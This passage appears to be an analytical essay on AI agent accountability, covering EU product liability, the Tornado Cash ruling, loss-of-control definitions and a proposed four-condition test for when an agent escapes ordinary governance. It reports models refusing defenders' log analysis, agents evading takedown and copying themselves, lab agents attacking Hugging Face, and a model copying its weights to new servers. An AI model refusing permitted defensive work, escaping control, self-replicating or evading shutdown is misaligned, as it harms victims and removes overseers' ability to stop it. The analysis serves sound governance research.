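The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, gives victims of defective products more companies to sue. EU countries must have national rules that do this in force from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and requires no proof that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products first sold or used commercially after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May 2026. The older rules still govern earlier products.

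The victim can first sue the manufacturer and the maker of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the fulfilment service provider, a firm that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product. If she can't identify any of these companies within the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces, broadly those that let consumers think they are buying from the marketplace or from a trader under its control.

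The rule is clever because the party best able to find the manufacturer pays if it doesn't. This gives every seller a reason to know where its products came from.

If nobody on the list can be held liable, or the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive allows but does not require countries to use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one, preferably without public money. A victim's chance of compensation then depends on where she lives.

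Under the directive, the dentist could sue the company that made the agent without knowing which ex-patient was using it, and the ex-patient's part in the harm wouldn't reduce what the company owed. But this would apply only if several conditions were met.

She would need to know which product it was, because the duty to name a supplier falls on a distributor of that product. That duty doesn't help someone who has only an email and doesn't know which software wrote it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover much of the software that anonymous operators like. A company that substantially modifies such software and supplies it commercially could count as the manufacturer, but a hobbyist who modifies it for fun probably wouldn't.

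The product must be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An agent that defames a stranger after its owner asked for a refund looks defective. One that writes cruel emails because its owner told it to is a harder case, although a court might decide that a safe product would have refused. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

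Finally, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. A practice couldn't claim for patients it lost over false emails, but if the emails made the dentist ill, she could claim for the illness and any income lost as a result. Only people can claim for their own harm, so organisations such as Hugging Face and Services Australia would have to rely on other laws.

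The time limits are fairly favorable to victims of hidden companies, because the three years for starting a case don't begin until the victim knows, or should know, which company is liable. But her right normally expires ten years after the product first went on sale, whether or not she has found the company. If an agent runs unattended for over a decade, claims against its maker could expire while it is still running.

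### Software that nobody can own

Governments can also act against a thing directly, by seizing it or forbidding people to deal with it. An American case showed that this may fail when nobody controls the thing. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency, which makes it hard to tell who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions covered its "smart contracts", programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. The creators of some of these programs had permanently given up the power to change or remove them.

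Users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions on it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts were not "property" under the relevant sanctions laws, so the Treasury had exceeded its authority (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody, including the creators, could own or control these programs, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024). BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that nobody could stop other people from using them either.

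The decision has limited reach. It interprets statutes, which Congress can rewrite, and other federal appeals courts don't have to follow it. BCLP points out that many organisations that run services on blockchains keep some control over those services, in which case the reasoning would not seem to apply. The ruling also concerned the programs, so it doesn't protect people who use them to launder money.

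Very few AI agents would resemble those contracts. An agent on a rented server is a set of files on the hosting company's machine, and the company can delete them. Copies on hijacked televisions are on devices that somebody owns. The ruling would matter more if part of an agent were an unchangeable contract, such as a wallet that automatically pays the agent's bills. The Treasury might then be unable to sanction the contract, though it could still have powers over people or companies that took the agent's money.

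Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts should sanction the agent itself, but judges would face a similar difficulty if they had to apply laws written for people and their possessions. A legislature could avoid this by defining "agent" in the law and specifying who must refuse to serve one. Such a ban would still work only on an agent that needed a law-abiding supplier.

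## Which attribution failures would count as escape from ordinary governance?

Suppose the emails about the dentist continue for six months and the police never find out who is behind them. One observer might see an ordinary unsolved crime, in which a person launched the agent and got away with it. A more alarmed observer would say that AI agents have already escaped society's control, because nobody the authorities can reach is able to stop this one. A more cautious observer would ask whether anyone, however well hidden, can still give the agent orders.

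### Somebody always chose to deploy it

In *Agent Accountability in the Real World*, an article for the security company Orange Cyberdefense, Li (2026) accepts that an agent may choose its next command, but argues that somebody still launched it, selected the model, set the goal, supplied the tools and passwords, and decided how long it could run. "Greater autonomy makes attribution more difficult, but it does not eliminate responsibility," Li writes. On this view, every failure to trace an agent to the people responsible is an enforcement gap.

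Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much broader case for treating AI like earlier inventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to step in. They add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable agent would still need someone to rent it a server.

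This view has some historical support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that internet worms once did billions of dollars of damage. Better patching, safer browsers and rewards for reporting flaws brought them under control without restrictions on access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the process was not smooth, and that for a while 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so its slow spread through the economy gives no protection against misuse.

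Some commentators read the Hugging Face attack similarly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) both give their diagnosis in the title. The second title borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the accidents that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. Joshua Saxe, who runs a security start-up, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", though he also expects people to look back on the incident as an inflection point.

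One weakness of this position is Li's claim that an agent cannot independently obtain servers, cloud accounts or network access. Palisade Research's copying experiments used badly defended targets, but they still show that this claim depends on what agents can do, so it could stop being true.

The attacks by OpenAI's own agents are also hard to reconcile with the idea that risks arise at deployment, because the models were still in testing or training. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company deploys an agent as soon as it runs the agent with tools. That is reasonable, but most of the chances to intervene disappear if deployment begins that early. When OpenAI's agents went looking for Hugging Face's servers, only OpenAI could have stopped them beforehand.

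Finally, even if someone chose to deploy an agent, perhaps no one can stop it now. For example, the person who launched it may have died.

### What would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. They say so in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with three *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI transforming the world much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The essay defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, only faster and more cheaply. A footnote repeats an earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which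 AI systems improve AI systems.

A fairly general-purpose personal assistant that works out of the box may be a nearer sign. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if one arrived in 2025 or 2026, though this account is second-hand. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because their view is a coherent whole and hard to mix with its rivals.

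None of these signs has much to do with attribution. An agent could defeat every attempt to stop it without being able to do a top human's job. The joint essay's one prediction directly relevant to untraceable agents is that before strong AGI, AI will mostly function as a tool and won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. An agent that ran for months with nobody in control would contradict this. The two-week attack by the agent in Operation Snowball partly fits that description, but a person was checking in on the agent.

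The deeper disagreement is over what the guide calls control without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI systems in check without first making them share human values, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that such control is not enough. In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* team agrees that it helps with weaker systems but expects it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both sides are predicting whether outside limits will hold against an agent that tries to get around them, and a good test of escape would measure whether they do.

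### Harm at machine speed

An agent may need only minutes to do damage that takes weeks to trace. *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, describes the Hugging Face attack as one in which nobody typed commands or watched a terminal. The agents took thousands of actions in short-lived computing environments, and according to Werner, their infrastructure moved itself to evade takedown attempts. Security teams have built their methods around human attackers, who take hours or days between steps.

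Hugging Face's defenders also asked several leading AI models to help analyse the attack logs, but the models refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. The team had to use a freely downloadable model with fewer restrictions.

One could conclude that machine-speed harm with no reachable operator already counts as escape from ordinary governance. The law protects people by deterring culprits and by stopping harm in progress, and it does neither if the harm is over before anyone can respond and no culprit is ever found. A victim is no better off because a hidden operator could in theory stop the agent, and no one can check whether that operator exists. A definition of escape based only on what victims and the police can observe would at least be usable.

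Werner doesn't draw this conclusion. He says "The AI acted on its own" is true but irrelevant to who is responsible, and compares it to a bank blaming its fraud-detection software for freezing every customer's account.

He is right not to, because on this definition ordinary computer programs escaped governance before AI agents existed. Spammers have been unreachable for decades, and worms have long spread in minutes. The definition would also cover hit-and-run drivers, who do their damage in a second and many of whom are never found. The Hugging Face case also shows that a victim may not need to identify anyone, since the company cut off the agents' access a week before it learned whose they were. But the argument is right that a remedy does little good if it always arrives after the harm, and any definition should take that into account.

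### When nobody is in control

On the strictest view, an agent has escaped only if no human controls it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control similarly. In its scenarios, one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An agent that a criminal controls therefore doesn't meet the definition, however well the criminal hides.

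Official definitions of loss of control differ more than they first appear to. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If copies of an agent were running on millions of televisions, and people could remove them only by replacing every set, the path to regaining control would be clear but ruinously expensive. This would be loss of control under the 2026 wording but arguably not under the 2025 wording. The EU's wording could cover something much smaller, such as a model that ignores every third shutdown command.

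The best argument for counting an agent as escaped only if nobody controls it is that laws work on people. As long as somebody controls an agent, the police can arrest that person, a court can threaten them with prison, and they may lose interest. None of this can stop an agent that nobody controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also allows for people who set out to create such an agent, whether from malice or because they think it wrong to restrict AI. Deliberately launching an agent therefore doesn't rule out a later loss of control.

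By itself, though, this definition sets the bar too high for the question here, because the Safety Report deals with particularly severe scenarios. In February 2026, it described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible and said that AI systems had shown persistence, the ability to keep going despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied code and weights to new servers after researchers presented them to it as its own. Agents have become more capable since then. Still, if an ownerless agent spread through the computers of small businesses for a year until the government ended it with an emergency order, this wouldn't be loss of control unless the order was extremely costly, even though every ordinary means of dealing with the agent would have failed.

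### Four conditions

None of these writers proposes the following test, which is an original synthesis of their arguments. An agent has escaped ordinary governance if, at a deadline that somebody fixed in advance, all four of these conditions hold:

1. Nobody can direct or stop the agent.
2. Its harm continues.
3. People have tried chokepoints and fallback remedies, and these have failed.
4. The agent's own goal-directed conduct caused that failure.

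The condition about control excludes agents with hidden operators. Suppose a fraudster's agent finds a new mail provider whenever an old one shuts it out. The harm continues and the chokepoints fail because the agent is resourceful, but the fraudster can still stop it with one message, and the police can make him do so if they find him. "Stop" here means stopping the agent through control over it, such as having its password or off switch. A hosting company that deletes the agent's files is an outsider withdrawing a service, so its efforts belong under remedies.

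To count as escape, the harm has to be continuing, because remedies can't stop harm that is over. An ownerless agent might wipe a hospital's records in one night and then delete itself. Nobody could have stopped it, and afterwards there would be no account left to close. This would be a disaster, but it resembles a hit-and-run, and the answers to it are prevention, backups and compensation. An uncomfortable consequence is that the worst agent attack in history might not count as an escape if it lasted an hour. The test sorts failures by kind, not severity, and a government would still have to respond to such an attack.

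Without the requirement that people have tried other remedies, cases of neglect would count as escape. Suppose an agent's owner has died, but its server is paid up for a year and the agent keeps pestering strangers with nobody directing it. The hosting company could delete the agent in an afternoon, but perhaps nobody has told the company about it.

This condition also depends on what counts as ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of extraordinary government intervention. It restricts activity because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses the normal process of making rules. Ordinary remedies have few or none of these marks. A mail provider that closes an account after complaints is responding to a harm that has happened and following its own rules. An emergency order against all downloadable models would have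 all three. An agent that only such an order could stop has escaped ordinary governance, even if the government could still stop it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that relying on a single chokepoint is brittle, and prefer to spread defences across society. The test should follow their advice. One failed attempt to close an account proves little if nobody has tried a patch or a spam filter, contacted the model vendor or hosting company, or brought a claim against the developer. But compensation alone should not count as success, because it doesn't stop the harm.

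The last condition separates the agent's conduct from other people's failings. Suppose an ownerless agent runs on a server whose owner ignores every complaint from abroad. The agent keeps running, but so would a website selling counterfeit handbags on the same server. If the same remedies would have failed against a fixed program in the agent's place, the agent's conduct did not cause the failure.

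"Goal-directed" here describes an agent's behaviour and implies nothing about what it feels or wants. Investigators could test for this by blocking the agent in one way and then another, and seeing whether it changes its methods to reach the same end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines the capabilities that matter for loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about consciousness.

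A builder might tell an agent to survive at all costs and then destroy the only key that could stop it. If the agent works out for itself how to survive, its evasion still counts as its own conduct. The builder is to blame for starting the agent but can no longer stop it. If he secretly kept a copy of the key, the agent is still his tool and fails the condition about control.

### The old worm

The Conficker worm seems to meet the first three conditions, since it kept infecting machines for years despite defenders' efforts, with nobody visibly directing it. A critic might argue that if Conficker doesn't count as escape, the test relies entirely on the last condition, which seems designed to treat AI as special.

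But Conficker followed fixed instructions, and the people who wrote it, not the worm, changed them in response to the defenders. Afterwards it survived mainly because computer owners neglected their machines. A critic could also fairly dispute whether the remedies failed, since the worm could do little without new instructions.

The difference also matters in practice, because a patch that stops a fixed worm today will still stop it next year, so defenders can win by being patient. An agent that looks for a new way in after each patch can make last month's remedy useless, so waiting helps the agent instead. It seems reasonable to use a separate word for that situation. Some cases will be borderline, such as a worm whose author gave it twenty ways in and a rule for choosing among them, but investigators could still ask whether it ever did anything that wasn't on the list.

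### Why the deadline has to come first

Without a deadline, believers in ordinary governance can never be proved wrong, because they can respond to any failed remedy by saying that the investigation needs more time. People who expect AI to escape may be too quick to call an agent unstoppable when it is still running on the second day. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer might have seemed unstoppable for most of a week, until its operator came forward and it went quiet.

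As with an attribution rate, the clock should start when the victim reports the harm, and it shouldn't restart when investigators find a new lead. For slow harms such as the dentist's emails, 90 days seems reasonable because it allows time for legal requests to several companies in turn, plus some delay. The exact limit matters less than choosing it before anyone knows the result.

An agent that copies itself needs a much shorter deadline. If its copies doubled every two days, one copy would become 128 in two weeks. After 90 days there would be 2⁴⁵ copies, or about 35 trillion, far more than the number of computers in the world. The spread would have hit some limit long before the deadline, so the test would be useless as a warning.

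Somebody also has to decide in advance how much harm counts as continuing. Suppose the dentist's patients received 200 emails a week before the providers acted and receive five a week afterwards. The harm continues, but it would be odd to say the remedies failed. A case could count as escape only if, for instance, at least half of the original harm remains at the deadline.

An escape may be temporary. If the limit is 90 days and defenders remove an agent on day 200, its escape lasted 110 days. This is another difference from loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, where people may never regain control or can do so only with enormous effort or loss.

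### Can anyone prove that nobody is in control?

A sceptic can always suppose that an agent has a hidden operator, because an operator who stays silent looks much like no operator at all. If that supposition were always enough to rule out escape, no case would ever count as one.

Investigators should be allowed to record "unknown" when they can't tell whether an agent has an operator. If the harm, remedies and conduct conditions all hold, they can then call the case a suspected escape. Defenders should respond as they would to a real escape, because they can't count on finding a person to arrest. This partly accepts the view that only what victims can observe matters, but it would still be wrong to announce that AI had escaped governance just because a search for a culprit failed.

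An attribution failure is never enough by itself to show that an agent has escaped ordinary governance. It matters mainly because it leaves open whether anyone is in control. The clearest case of escape might involve no attribution failure at all. If a company admitted that an agent was its own, publicly tried to stop it and failed, there would be no need to ask whether a hidden operator was controlling it.

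### More cases than investigators

Attribution could also break down because agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. This worries Chocron and colleagues more than whether investigators can trace a single agent. Every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, each with its own records and delays.

They compare this with the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVE, where submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the American standards agency that adds technical details to the entries, dealt with nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But its backlog kept growing, and it now has to put the riskiest flaws first. Chocron and colleagues expect agents to bring another jump, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026,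 up from less than 5% in 2025.

The arithmetic of a backlog is simple. If *λ* incidents arrive each month and investigators can complete *μ* investigations, then when *λ* is larger than *μ* they can deal with at most a share of

*μ* / *λ*,

and the backlog grows by *λ* − *μ* each month. With 150 incidents a month and a capacity of 100, they can investigate two thirds, and 600 cases are waiting after a year. With 10,000 incidents a month, they can investigate only 1%. All 10,000 might be solvable. But if investigators choose cases at random, each incident has a 99% chance of going uninvestigated, which is unlikely to deter anybody.

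That would be a serious failure, but under the four-condition test it would be the same kind of failure as spam, on a larger scale. Each of those agents may have an operator who could switch it off, and the backlog exists because there are too few investigators. Similarly, NIST responded to its backlog of software flaws by setting priorities, as overworked agencies usually do, and hardly anyone would say that software flaws have escaped governance. The Gartner forecast is also weak evidence of untraceable harm, because a business that adds an agent to its accounting software normally has no reason to hide.

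The number of incidents also overstates investigators' workload. Chocron and colleagues note that one operator can run many agents at once, which makes the problem worse if investigators treat each incident separately but better if they can group incidents by account. If 200 operators were behind the 10,000 incidents, investigators who can handle 100 cases a month could investigate all the operators in two months. Chokepoints help for the same reason, as when banks stopped serving spammers without a separate investigation of every email.

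A random sample would show whether a backlog has causes other than a lack of staff. Investigators could draw 50 cases from it, give each one all the resources it needs, and count how many they resolve by the deadline. If they reached the operator or stopped the harm in 45, the problem would be a lack of staff, which money and faster searches of vendors' logs could largely solve. If they succeeded in only five, they would need to find out why. The operators might be abroad, the logs might have expired, or the agents might have no operator.

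A high volume of cases could contribute to a real escape if an ownerless agent learned that it lasts longer when investigators are busy, and flooded them with false reports or decoys. The agent itself would then have caused the backlog.

### Five cases

The table applies the test to typical versions of five cases. An individual agent could of course differ from the typical one.

| Case | Nobody can direct or stop it | Harm continues | Remedies tried and failed | Agent's own conduct is the cause | Classification |
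|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab agent traced late | No, the company can stop it | Usually not | No | No | Containment breach with a slow trace |
| Anonymous agent | No, its operator is hiding | Often | Sometimes | Rarely, since the operator can replace what it loses | Enforcement gap |
| Agent on stolen accounts | No, the thief can stop it | Until the owner or vendor notices | Not usually, because cancelling a key works | Rarely | Enforcement gap, with a trace that leads to the wrong person |
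| Forgotten agent | No, the owner could stop it if reminded | Until the money runs out | No, nobody has tried | No | Neglect |
| Self-sustaining agent | Yes, if the builder kept no control | Only if its work is harmful | Unknown until somebody tries | Possibly | Potential escape |

The lab agents of 2026 defeated some controls, but those were technical limits set by their own companies. At Hugging Face, an ordinary remedy, cutting off access, ended the break-in. Such an agent would escape ordinary governance if its company shut down every copy it could find and other copies kept attacking from elsewhere, moving whenever a hosting firm removed them, until the deadline had passed.

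An arrest would reveal a lot about whether an anonymous agent has escaped ordinary governance. If the police seize the operator's computers and the harm stops, he was probably behind it. If the harm continues, an accomplice may have taken over, so investigators would want to check whether anyone is still logging in or sending orders. The case would count as escape if the operator cooperated and sent a genuine command to stop, but the agent ignored it and kept replacing the accounts it lost. The operator's word alone that he can't stop the agent should not be accepted, because he has an obvious reason to say so.

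An agent running on stolen accounts may seem to be evading control when someone is simply supplying it with new accounts. A thief with fifty stolen API keys can replace each one that a vendor cancels, and the vendor may see the same pattern of use move from customer to customer. Records from the agent's sessions would show where the new keys came from. The case would be closer to escape if the agent was finding and stealing keys unprompted. It would count as escape only if the thief had also lost control of the agent and the cancellations had failed to reduce the harm by the deadline.

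Forgotten agents are the furthest from escape, since a reminder to the owner or a complaint to the hosting company would normally be enough to stop them. If the owner sends the command to stop, the host deletes the files, and the same agent turns up on a server that nobody rented for it, then it copied itself without being asked. That would be alarming, but the new host could still delete it, so the agent would count as having escaped only if it kept evading deletion.

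A self-sustaining agent is the closest case to escape because its builder may have removed the off switch on purpose. Its permissions also matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. But an agent that funds itself by translating menus and harms nobody hasn't escaped in any sense that calls for police action. Suppose instead that it turns to fraud, and that hosting companies, model vendors and payment services start to refuse it. If it runs out of money or servers, ordinary governance has worked, even though there was never anyone to arrest. If it replaces each service faster than the companies can cut it off, and most of the fraud is still going on at the deadline, it has escaped ordinary governance.
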